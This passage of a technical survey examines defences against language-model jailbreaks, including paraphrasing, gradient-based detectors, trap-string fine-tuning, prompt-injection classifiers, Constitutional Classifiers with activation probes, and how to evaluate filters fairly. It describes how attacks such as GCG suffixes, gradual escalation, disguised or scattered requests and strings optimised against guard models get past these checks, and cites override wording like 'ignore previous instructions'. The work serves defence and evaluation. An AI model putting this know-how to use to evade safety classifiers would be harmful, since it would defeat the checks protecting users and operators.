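| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect. This made little difference on Alpaca, which answered almost every harmful request even without the suffix. With paraphrasing, Alpaca answered harmful requests less often than normal because GPT-3.5 sometimes recognised a harmful prompt and refused to paraphrase it. Paraphrasing also weakened the persuasive prompts that Zeng and colleagues tested, but many still worked.

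Paraphrasing lowered scores on AlpacaEval, the set of ordinary instructions, by about 10% overall and by 15% for Guanaco. The paraphraser sometimes answered the instruction instead of rewording it, so the target model received an answer and thanked the user for it. Jain and colleagues also limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens, which would discard much of a long document or a set of worked examples. If an operator paraphrased only flagged prompts, a false alarm would make an honest user's answer somewhat worse instead of blocking it.

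An attacker who has the paraphraser's weights can attack it too. Jain and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat as the paraphraser and ran GCG on it to find an input that made it output a chosen ten-token adversarial string exactly. Keeping the paraphraser and its instructions secret makes this harder, though Jain and colleagues left open how well such an attack would transfer.

Retokenisation is a milder change that alters only how the tokeniser divides the text. A tokeniser normally builds long tokens by merging shorter pieces, and skipping some merges at random might turn "studying" into "study" and "ing". When Jain and colleagues skipped 40% of the merges, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon-7B.

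That is much weaker protection than paraphrasing, and it also lowered AlpacaEval win rates, from 54.4% to 47.6% for Vicuna and from 53.2% to 48.9% for Guanaco. Splitting the tokens made Vicuna less likely to refuse plain harmful requests too, so these succeeded 11% of the time instead of 6%. Models may have learned to refuse requests only in their usual tokenisation, and Jain and colleagues suggest that training on split tokens could help. They also tried an attack made of single characters separated by spaces, which leaves fewer merges to skip, but it did no better than the original attack against retokenisation on Vicuna or Guanaco.

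### Detectors that use the model's gradients

The gradients that help an attacker find a suffix can also serve a defender who owns the model. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, describe how one such detector, GradSafe, works. It pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss on that reply, this time with respect to the model's weights. For harmful prompts, the gradients on certain safety-related weights tend to point in a similar direction. GradSafe averages the gradients of some known harmful prompts into a reference g, and scores a new prompt by

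score = cos(gradient for the prompt, g)

The cosine is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the reference is (3, 4), a gradient of (6, 8) scores 1 and one of (4, −3) scores 0. The detector needs one backward pass and no generated text, so it can run before the model replies.

Gradient Cuff takes a measure of the model's tendency to refuse and estimates how steeply it changes around the prompt. It uses the size of this gradient to separate attacks from harmless prompts, and needs no stored reference.

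Du and colleagues compared both with other defences on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the three models. JSAA is a random search for suffixes. The fourth column includes two further suffix attacks.

| Defence | GCG | Genetic AutoDAN | JSAA | All five attacks | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 46% | 85% | 53% | None |
| Perplexity filter | 5% | 46% | 85% | 36% | 0.1 s |
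| SmoothLLM | 4% | 38% | 51% | 23% | 39 s |
| GradSafe | 35% | 39% | 85% | 51% | 2.4 s |
| Gradient Cuff | 2% | 9% | 31% | 10% | 34 s |

GradSafe stopped almost nothing except AutoDAN attacks on Llama, possibly because these suffixes are designed to make replies such as "Sure" likely, which may also change the gradient that GradSafe measures. Its threshold may also have been poorly suited to some models. Gradient Cuff did much better on average, but JSAA still succeeded on 92% of requests to Qwen when Gradient Cuff was in use. The comparison covers only attacks, so a low success rate could partly reflect a defence that also refuses harmless requests.

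Sheta and colleagues tested GradSafe on conversations, where the harmful aim may emerge over several turns. They ran the detector on Llama 3.1 8B with 537 human-written jailbreaks. The detector scored a sliding window of user turns, ignoring the model's replies, and kept the highest score.

The result depended heavily on which harmless conversations were used for comparison. With 183 polished conversations that Gemini had written about topics such as cooking and travel, a three-turn window had an AUROC of 0.98. With 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, the AUROC fell to 0.76. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Some of the WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates, which the researchers kept as part of normal traffic, so a few of the flags may have been correct. Such conversations could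 explain the 90.9% rate only if they made up most of the sample.

The next table gives the AUROC against real conversations. The Crescendo column covers 149 successful attacks by the automated method that moves towards its goal in small steps.

| User turns scored together | Human-written jailbreaks, Llama 3.1 | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 | Human-written jailbreaks, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
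| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, adding context made detection worse. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution by the harmless turns in a window, which contribute gradients unrelated to the attack. Ordinary text similarly dilutes a suffix's perplexity. Even the best setting caught only 51% of the human-written jailbreaks when it flagged 10% of harmless conversations.

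On Crescendo attacks, GradSafe does worse than chance for every window longer than one turn. The attacker's messages are formal and polite, and the harmful content usually appears only in the model's replies, which the detector doesn't score. Real users sometimes write about upsetting or sensitive subjects in ways that raise the score. Flagging low scores instead would miss the human-written jailbreaks, which score high. GradSafe failed even though these attacks were not designed to evade it.

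On Qwen2.5-7B, with a reference built in the same way, the detector was only slightly better than chance and did best when given the whole conversation, so dilution can't be the whole explanation. Sheta and colleagues also tried three simple repairs on Llama, including subtracting a score for the context and building the reference from multi-turn attacks, but all three lowered the AUROC. A company using such a detector would have to calibrate it on its own model and traffic, and would still need another way to catch gradual escalation.

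### Changing the model to mislead the search

The defences so far take the model as it is. TrapSuffix, the method that Du and colleagues propose, fine-tunes the model so that an optimiser goes astray. They choose 100 trap strings that rarely occur in ordinary text and train a small set of added weights with LoRA. The training has four aims besides preserving the model's general abilities:

- A suffix that contains a trap should give the attacker a lower loss than the same suffix without one.
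- The loss on such suffixes should still be high enough that they rarely produce a harmful answer.
- The gradient should rank a trap above all other replacements, so that an algorithm like GCG shortlists it.
- A prompt with a trap should get a harmless reply that doesn't sound like a refusal, so that attack software looking for refusal phrases stops too early.

The search then either settles on a suffix that doesn't work or produces one containing a trap that the operator can look for. The attacker's loss fell further on the defended models than on the undefended ones, even though far fewer attacks on the defended models succeeded. The genetic version of AutoDAN stops when refusal phrases disappear, and 96% to 100% of its apparent successes were false.

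Du and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 0.01 with their defence, compared with 0.53 without one. The 0.01 is a fraction, meaning 1%, although the paper's abstract gives it as 0.01%. They also count a successful jailbreak as defended if its suffix contains a trap. They ran five attacks on 100 requests to each of three models, and 124 of the 1,500 attempts (about 8%) produced a harmful answer. A check for traps identified the suffix in 109 of those. The 1% figure therefore describes the protection an operator would get by blocking every prompt that contains a trap. An operator who only traced attacks afterwards would also have let those 109 answers through.

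Blocking can cause false alarms. Du and colleagues propose setting the threshold for traps at a high percentile of their frequency in ordinary instructions, such as the 80th, and used a threshold of zero. Under the 80th-percentile rule alone, up to a fifth of ordinary prompts could contain a trap. An operator would need to measure the actual rate on its own traffic before blocking prompts.

Du and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. They ran GCG on Qwen2.5-7B with some or all of the traps forbidden, and it failed on all 25 requests. It also failed with up to 4,000 steps, eight times as many as in the original GCG experiments. Without the defence, GCG succeeded on 28% of requests to this model, which would be about seven out of 25. The result is encouraging but covers only one attack on one model. The traps mislead a search that follows the loss on an affirmative opening,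 so an attacker could change the objective to score the complete answer, and might then notice that the search has gone wrong.

The added weights take up about 16 megabytes and don't slow the model down, and the check for traps takes a fraction of a millisecond. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 71.8% to 70.2% for Qwen, from 64.7% to 64.0% for Llama and, more sharply, from 54.6% to 50.4% for Vicuna. Only someone who can retrain the model can use this defence, and larger models need more computation to train. Du and colleagues state that the defence doesn't cover jailbreaks that work through meaning alone, because they involve no suffix search for the traps to mislead.

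## Classifiers trained to recognise harm or attack

Perplexity filters, trap strings and similar detectors look for signs that someone has optimised an input, so they don't help against a good cover story. A trained classifier can cover both kinds of jailbreak, depending on the examples it learns from. An attack detector learns the marks of a jailbreak or an injection, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. A guard model learns to recognise harmful requests and answers, whether or not anyone is attacking the system. For a developer who has banned pancake recipes, the two would differ on inputs like these:

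| Input | Attack detector | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| A plain request for the recipe | Passes it | Flags it |
| An order to ignore all rules, then a request for a poem | Flags it | Passes it |
| The recipe request followed by an optimised string | Flags it if it has learned to recognise such strings | Flags it unless the string disrupts the classifier |
| The kitchen inspector's message | Probably passes it | Flags it if the request is still recognisable |

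### Detectors that look for an attack

Meta's PromptGuard 2 is an attack detector small enough to run without a GPU. It targets explicit jailbreak techniques, such as telling a model to disregard its instructions or play an unrestricted character, and imitating a chat system's internal formatting (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025, *LlamaFirewall*). Attackers reuse much the same wording, so a small classifier can learn it. The table shows results on English prompts.

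| Detector | AUROC | Attacks detected when flagging 1% of harmless prompts | Time per 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 92.4 ms |
| PromptGuard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.980 | 97.5% | 92.4 ms |
| PromptGuard 2, 22 million parameters | 0.995 | 88.7% | 19.3 ms |

The older detector has a higher AUROC than the larger new one, but it missed almost four-fifths of the attacks at a usable threshold. Meta built this test from datasets it hadn't used in training but keeps it private, so outsiders can't check the figures.

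The techniques that Chennabasappa and colleagues list don't include optimised suffixes, which are runs of word fragments that have little in common with a phrase like "ignore previous instructions". PromptGuard 2 might still flag these suffixes if its training data contained similar strings. It may also miss a planted instruction that reads like an ordinary request. LlamaFirewall, the software package that includes PromptGuard 2, therefore has an experimental second component that uses a larger model to compare an agent's reasoning with the user's goal. This component should stop an agent that is meant to be planning a holiday but starts summarising the user's chat history for a stranger, even if PromptGuard 2 found nothing.

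Operators need to check which attacks a detector covers. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* states that its detector for English prompt injections "does not detect jailbreak attacks". On 20,000 prompts from datasets outside its training, the detector found 99.74% of the injections, 91.59% of the prompts it flagged were injections, and its overall accuracy was 95.25%. These figures imply that it flagged about 9% of the harmless prompts, roughly the same rate as the windowed perplexity filter that Jain and colleagues tested.

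Prompt length can also matter, because PromptGuard 2 can process only 512 tokens at once. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning each one. Protect AI's sample code instead cuts the prompt off at 512 tokens. An operator who copied that code unchanged would leave the rest of a long prompt unchecked, including any suffix at the end. Splitting the prompt avoids this but, as with perplexity windows, makes false alarms more likely for long documents.

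### Guard models that judge content

A guard model needs a definition of harm. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, put that definition in the model's input. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as a classifier that receives four things:

- numbered categories of harm, each with a description of what is and isn't acceptable
- an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the model's
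- the conversation
- the format for the verdict

The first word of the verdict is "safe" or "unsafe", and an unsafe verdict also lists the categories that the text violates. The classifier's score is the probability that the first word is "unsafe". If the score is 0.3, an operator with a threshold of 0.2 would block the text, and one with a threshold of 0.5 would let it through.

Inan and colleagues assess prompts and answers separately because one can be safe when the other is not. In their example, a user asks a safe question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo, which falls under criminal planning.

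The developer in the pancake example could add a category for pancake recipes without retraining the classifier, because Inan and colleagues trained it to apply the categories listed in its input instead of a fixed definition of harm. They randomly removed categories from the training inputs, and when they removed every category that a text violated, they changed the text's label to "safe". The classifier may still work less well on a new category than on one from training, but adding a few examples of the new category to the input can help.

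### How a guard model can stop a string it doesn't recognise

A GCG suffix leaves the harmful request in plain English, so a guard model that checks the prompt can flag it based on the request alone. A guard model that checks only the answer, as Llama Guard 3 did in Li and Liu's tests, never receives the suffix.

This works only if the classifier can interpret the harmful text. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports that requests in base64, simple ciphers or less widely supported languages such as Zulu could get past Llama Guard. It adds that Llama Guard's training data contained no jailbreaks, so the classifier could not learn from it how attackers disguise requests. Disguised answers can get past a classifier for the same reason.

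A standard gradient attack leaves both the request and the answer undisguised. It optimises a string to make the model begin its answer with a chosen phrase in ordinary English, and the rest of the answer usually continues in ordinary English too. An attacker could also ask for a disguised answer, but the string would then have to make the model do a harder task.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models with a narrow scope, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their "constitution" is a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the restricted list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used a model without safety training to write both permitted and restricted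 questions and answers. They then translated and paraphrased these and combined them with known jailbreak techniques, so that the training data would include the same content in many forms. To cover a new danger, the developers add rules to the list, generate more examples and retrain the classifiers.

The 2025 system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. The output classifier updated its score at every token, so the system could stop an answer partway through. Sharma and colleagues list GCG among the attacks that this classifier mitigates. In an automated test, which used 10,000 synthetic prompts according to Anthropic's summary, the classifiers raised the share of jailbreak attempts refused from 14% to over 95%. They also increased the refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

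Cunningham and colleagues report that further testing exposed a second weakness besides disguised answers. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text so that the input classifier missed it. Such tricks also make the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. But the loss varied, so attackers might find a disguise that weakens the model less.

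In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues introduced the exchange classifier, a filter that reads the prompt and answer together. It also helps with requests that are split into scattered pieces, which often become recognisable once the model starts combining the pieces.

This change may weaken the defence against gradient attacks. An exchange classifier processes the prompt as well as the output, including any string designed to mislead it, whereas an attacker can influence an output-only classifier only through what the model writes. Cunningham and colleagues note that an operator could run both kinds together, though their system used only exchange classifiers.

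A two-stage cascade reduced the added computation. A small classifier checks every exchange and sends anything suspicious to a larger one. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable, because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal. In the first version, about 10% of traffic went to the second stage.

### Linear probes on the model's activations

The production version of the cascade replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the protected model's activations. At token t, the probe gives the probability of harm as

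p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at that token, usually from all the model's layers. W is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and b is a learned constant. Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −1. The raw score, or logit, is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which σ turns into a probability of 0.82.

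Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter open model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate four-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

A single odd token could set off a probe like this, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the logits over 16 tokens during training. If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 12, the odd token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.99%, but the average logit of −3 gives under 5%. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

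Training a probe that scores text as the model writes it raises another problem. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer may begin with harmless words. Penalising the probe equally at every token would teach it to treat those opening words as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the loss at each token by

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / [sum of exp(z̄_s / τ) over all positions s]

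where z̄_t is the averaged logit and the constant τ was set to 1. If an exchange has averaged logits of −3, −3 and 3, the last position gets about 99.5% of the weight. The probe therefore pays almost no penalty for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on any position where the probe wrongly gives a high score, which is useful because one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

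Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on attacks saved from human red-teaming, with a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the production system, when the probe's score is high enough to trigger the second stage, the final score is

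z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the combined logit is −0.7, so a low classifier logit can outweigh a moderately high one from the probe. About 5.5% of traffic reaches this stage, and 0.05% is refused.

### What the red-teaming found

Cunningham and colleagues offered bounties of up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on most questions in a subject. Testers had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a checklist, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. The researchers classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced more than five such answers.

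| System | Added computation, relative to the first row | Live traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Production cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

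Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the production system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail.

One discovered vulnerability is weak evidence of how often the production system fails. If it and the separate classifiers were equally vulnerable per query, and queries were independent, a split in vulnerabilities of 13 to 1 or better for the production system would still occur about 15% of the time. The three systems with exchange classifiers had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries combined, which is stronger evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps. The rounds of testing also differed in ways that affect the comparison. For example, testers of the last two systems received sample questions and checklists, which should have made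 their attacks better.

Bounty testers found one universal jailbreak for the single exchange classifier, after 100 hours of work. They found none for the two-stage cascade, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The results also provide little evidence about gradient strings. Most testers sent prompts through an interface, and they couldn't compute gradients on Anthropic's private models. The classifiers may well stop an ordinary GCG attack that leaves the request and the answer in plain words. A string optimised to lower the classifier's own score would be a different test, which bounty testers had no direct way to run.

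The refusal rate was measured on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. It is far lower than the false positive rates of most other filters described so far, but few ordinary users ask about anything close to these weapons. A guard model that covered violence, drugs, fraud and self-harm would receive many more borderline requests and would probably refuse honest users more often.

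### Optimising against the classifier itself

A guard model computes the probability of a verdict, so someone with its weights can use gradients to make "safe" more likely, just as GCG makes "Sure" more likely. *Claudini* (2026) tests how well this works on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe according to a written policy. AI coding agents developed new attack algorithms from existing ones, and the researchers tested the new algorithms on 40 harmful requests that the agents hadn't seen. The best earlier method got 47.5% of the requests past the classifier, and the best new one got 80%. A second, independent run of the agents produced a method that reached 75%.

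The suffixes in this experiment followed harmful requests in plain words, so the classifier could be fooled even when the request was legible. The 80% success rate covers only getting past the filter. For a jailbreak to succeed, the protected model would also have to answer. The researchers consider the potential for serious misuse limited because the methods need gradients from the target.

Optimised inputs can also look ordinary. *Auditing the Gatekeepers*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes attacks on "AI judges", language models that check text for safety or quality, and claims a 99% success rate across several kinds of model. The attack strings had far lower perplexity than GCG suffixes, so a perplexity filter would be unlikely to catch them.

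In the research behind that report, *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tested judge models that mark answers to questions, mostly in mathematics, as correct or incorrect. They state that they didn't try to bypass safety filters. Their highest success rates come from tests in which the string replaced the entire answer. When they added the strings to a wrong answer instead, the average success rate was 58.1% on the most vulnerable judge, 27.5% on another and 0% on two specialised ones. The 99% figure therefore isn't a measured rate for safety filters, but the work does show that fluent text can flip a language model's yes-or-no verdict, which is a reason to test guard models for the same fault.

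### How defenders can respond

The simplest defence is to keep the classifier's weights private, as Anthropic does. Sharma and colleagues also left some details of their system out of the paper for security. A shop that guards its assistant with an unmodified copy of Llama Guard or PromptGuard lacks this protection, because attackers can download the same classifier and test their attacks on it. Training a private classifier on the shop's own examples would make those tests less reliable, though a string computed on the public version might still work against the private one.

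Keeping a classifier's internals secret isn't enough on its own to protect it. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the government institute UK AISI, showed in 2026 that automated optimisation can succeed against deployed classifiers without gradients. The work took months of research and development, whereas Constitutional Classifiers are meant to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added measures against this attack.

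A defender can also require each input to pass several checks. If a string had a 20% chance of passing each of two independent checks, it would have a 4% chance of passing both. Real checks are never fully independent, and an attacker who can measure both may optimise against both at once. A probe and a separate classifier are a promising pair because they use different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that their scores on attacks agreed less than those of two separate classifiers.

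A string that kept the probe's score low would avoid the combined check, because the production cascade sends an exchange to the second classifier only if that score is high enough. Cunningham and colleagues make this harder by setting the threshold low, so that about one in eighteen ordinary exchanges goes to the second classifier. An operator could also send it a random sample of the remaining exchanges to find out what the probe misses.

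Another option is retraining on successful attacks, which Unit 42 says can reduce the success rate from about 99% to near zero. Li and colleagues found a similar result with a judge called Omni-Judge, but only for strings like those in the training set.

| Strings used to test Omni-Judge | Before retraining | After simple retraining | After retraining on a balanced mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same families as in training | 99.1% | 0.0% | Not compared here |
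| Families held out of training | 30.4% | 32.3% | 10.0% |

Simple retraining didn't help against the held-out strings. Retraining on a balanced mix of nine types of string, sorted by how they seemed to work, brought the rate down to 10.0%. The rate was 12.3% on 3,954 more strings found in a new search. Retraining therefore works better when the examples are varied, but it leaves gaps that another search can find. Judges based on Qwen models did better on unfamiliar strings, even after simple retraining.

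Cleaning the input can also help, though again this depends on the model. Removing strings that contained special symbols, formatting markers or words associated with a verdict cut the attack success rate on Omni-Judge from 30.4% to 1.4%. On a judge based on Qwen3-30B, the rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text worked nearly as well.

Defenders can also count the flags on each account, as Jain and colleagues suggested for perplexity filters. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the paper on the UK AISI research, notes that the attack triggered a relatively large number of flags and recommends monitoring traffic in batches. The researchers' accounts were exempt from bans, but UK AISI says repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on a standard account.

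Counting flags is much more practical when the false positive rate is low. At 0.05%, an honest user who sends 1,000 messages would get 0.5 flags on average. If false alarms were independent, only about 2 such users in 10,000 would get five or more. An attacker who sent 1,000 messages and had only 5% of them flagged would get about 50. Cunningham and colleagues relied on a similar difference to exclude people who were using the bounty accounts for other purposes. They counted queries only from users with a refusal rate above 5%, a hundred times the rate on live traffic.

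A biologist could trigger many more false alarms than this calculation allows for, so human review is still necessary. Attackers can also split their queries among many accounts, so the operator has to look for similar prompts across accounts as well as repeated flags on one. Neither kind of monitoring will detect a search that someone runs on a downloaded model, because the operator sees only the finished string.

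## Testing whether a filter works

Whether a filter detects 99% of attacks in a test depends on which attacks the tester used, which harmless prompts they used to set the threshold, and what the attacker knew. The procedure below checks these points, and each step corrects a fault that can make a filter look better than it is.

1. State what the attacker has access to and how many attempts or how much computation they get.
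2. Fix the false positive rate on traffic like the service's own, including code and several languages, and then leave the threshold alone.
3. Compare attacks with harmless texts of similar perplexity.
4. Test on whole families of attack that the developer didn't use for training or tuning.
5. Report results for optimised and persuasive attacks separately.
6. Let attackers adapt to the filter.
7. Count the harmful answers that attackers obtain as well as the prompts that the filter flags.

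### The attacker's access and budget

If an attack has a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt, it will succeed at least once 64% of the time in 50 attempts and 98% of the time in 200. A filter tested with 50 attempts per request would therefore look much better than an equally good one tested with 200. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* gives all the techniques in a category the same query limit when selecting attacks for its tests. The limit reflects the price real attackers pay for queries and the risk that repeated suspicious queries will attract attention.

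A query limit restricts a gradient attack less, because the attacker runs most of the optimisation on their own copy of a model. An evaluation should therefore also state how much computation the attacker can use, which model's weights they have, and whether they can see the filter's score or only whether it blocked the message.

### False positives on real traffic

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on four open models. One was a windowed perplexity filter, and the other four used the models' activations or gradients. The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied it to ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts. The perplexity filter flagged 12% to 17% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, another set of real users' prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations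 of detector and model flagged more than 5%. The researchers used just 200 prompts to set each threshold, but they calculate that chance alone would push a rate above about 9% only one time in twenty.

Resetting the thresholds using real prompts brought the false positive rates close to 5% but reduced detection. On Llama 2, the perplexity filter's average detection rate across twelve attack families fell from 34% to 25%.

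A small change in a filter's false positive rate can greatly change the share of attacks it detects. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. On Llama 2, it had an AUROC of 0.94 against a family of attacks called SAA, which put an optimised suffix into a ready-made template. It detected 11% of these attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% of the attacks when it flagged 7.6%. With a target false positive rate of 1%, none of the detectors that used activations or gradients averaged more than 42% detection across the twelve attack families.

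Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, looked for harmless text that sets off prompt-injection detectors. A classifier they trained flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in an ordinary test, but 31% of 872 harmless prompts, taken from public collections, that mentioned topics such as security or system prompts. On a larger set, with 600 deliberately difficult prompts added, Protect AI's detector flagged 22% and PromptGuard 2 flagged 15% at their default settings. Raising the threshold wouldn't have fixed the trained classifier's false positives, because the classifier scored about a third of the larger set at 0.9 or higher out of 1.

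Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the rates don't predict what an average service would see. However, a company that sells software to security teams would receive many such prompts. A detector's mistakes also varied by subject. A classifier based on DistilBERT flagged about 25% of harmless legal texts, although this rate varied widely between training runs. It flagged 3% of harmless code but caught just 44% of the attacks phrased for programming.

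An overall false positive rate can hide differences like these, so an evaluation should report the rate for each kind of traffic. Shire and Kim tested only English, but a service with customers in other countries also needs samples in their languages. Boreiko and colleagues' bigram filter rejected far more requests in German and Finnish than in English. The target false positive rate should usually be well below 1%, because most flags are false when attacks are rare.

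Once the threshold is set, it should stay the same for every test, because an operator can't retune the filter for each message. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, uses one fixed threshold across its datasets. Choosing a new threshold for each dataset would hide the failures that Tehabsim and colleagues found.

### Harmless texts with the same perplexity

If all the attacks in a test are gibberish and all the harmless prompts are plain English, any detector that responds to strange text will do well. To check whether a detector uses any other signal, a tester can sort the attacks into narrow bands of perplexity and draw the same number of harmless texts from each band. If 60 of 100 attacks have a perplexity between 10 and 30 and the other 40 are between 1,000 and 3,000, then 60 harmless texts should come from the first band and 40 from the second. A perplexity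 threshold will then do little better than chance, so any detection beyond that must come from another signal. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used this kind of matching to test CPD Online.

Matching is hardest for GCG strings, because few harmless texts have such high perplexity. Encoded data, part numbers and garbled text may be the best available matches. A matched set is deliberately unlike normal traffic, so it shouldn't be used to set the threshold or estimate the false positive rate.

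### Attacks the developer never saw

Developers often train a classifier on part of each dataset and test it on the rest. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared this with testing on whole datasets left out of training, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total. A classifier based on Llama 3.1's activations had an AUROC of 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 on the left-out datasets. The chance that a random attack scored below a random harmless prompt therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, the AUROC fell by 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

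Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text. A classifier could do well on them by recognising, for example, that a text was formatted like the emails in a harmless collection. Fomin showed that this was possible by training a separate classifier that identified a prompt's source dataset with up to 96.6% accuracy. Standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight in training, didn't close the gap.

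Two datasets can contain the same kind of attack, so a tester should also hold out whole attack families from training. A filter trained on GCG could be tested on the gradient-based AutoDAN. The test prompts should vary in their requests as well as their suffixes. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the published SAA prompts all contained the same underlying request, so a detector could have caught or missed all of them because of that request. They built a new set with 850 different requests, and MTK's detection rate on Llama 2 stayed at about 11%.

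Changing a filter to catch one family of attacks can make it worse at catching others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful prompts that MTK uses for comparison with prompts resembling SAA attacks, then reset the threshold. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but the average for the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 44% to 32%, and the average for the others fell from 47% to 10%. A developer who adds examples of a new attack therefore has to retest the filter on all the old attacks.

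### Separate results for optimised and persuasive attacks

Tehabsim and colleagues tested a perplexity filter with a target false positive rate of 1%. It detected every SAA attack on three of the four models, but its average detection rate across all twelve attack families was only 9% to 17%. On Mistral, its detection rate for the eleven families other than SAA must have averaged about 4%. The same filter could therefore have looked excellent or useless, depending on whether the test used mostly SAA prompts or mostly persuasive ones.

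A filter can also detect one optimised attack and miss another. With a target of 5%, MTK on Llama 3 detected 95% of GCG attacks and almost no SAA attacks. It detected 41% to 73% of persuasive prompts, depending on which model wrote them. Each set of persuasive prompts contained only 19 to 44 prompts, so one prompt could change a result by two to five percentage points. An evaluation should give the number of prompts next to each rate.

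### Attackers who adapt

All the attacks in these tests existed before the tester chose the filter. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested defences against attackers who adapt to them and have plenty of computing power. They criticise developers for testing defences on fixed collections of old attacks, or with a general method such as GCG that is given little computing power and not adapted to the defence.

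Nasr and colleagues treat every adaptive attack as a loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores them against the defended system, selects the best and uses them to update the search. They used four families of attack:

- **Gradient methods:** GCG, with the model's loss as the score.
- **Reinforcement learning:** an attacker model makes five attempts in a session, seeing the system's output and a score after each. It gets 32 sessions for each target, and training adjusts its weights between them.
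- **Search:** a language model revises the best earlier attempts, and a second model rates the results from 1 to 10. The limit was 800 queries.
- **People:** more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 published defences, using the attacks that seemed most likely to work against each one. Most had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attack |
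|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Detectors | Protect AI | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | 94% |
| | Model Armor | 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
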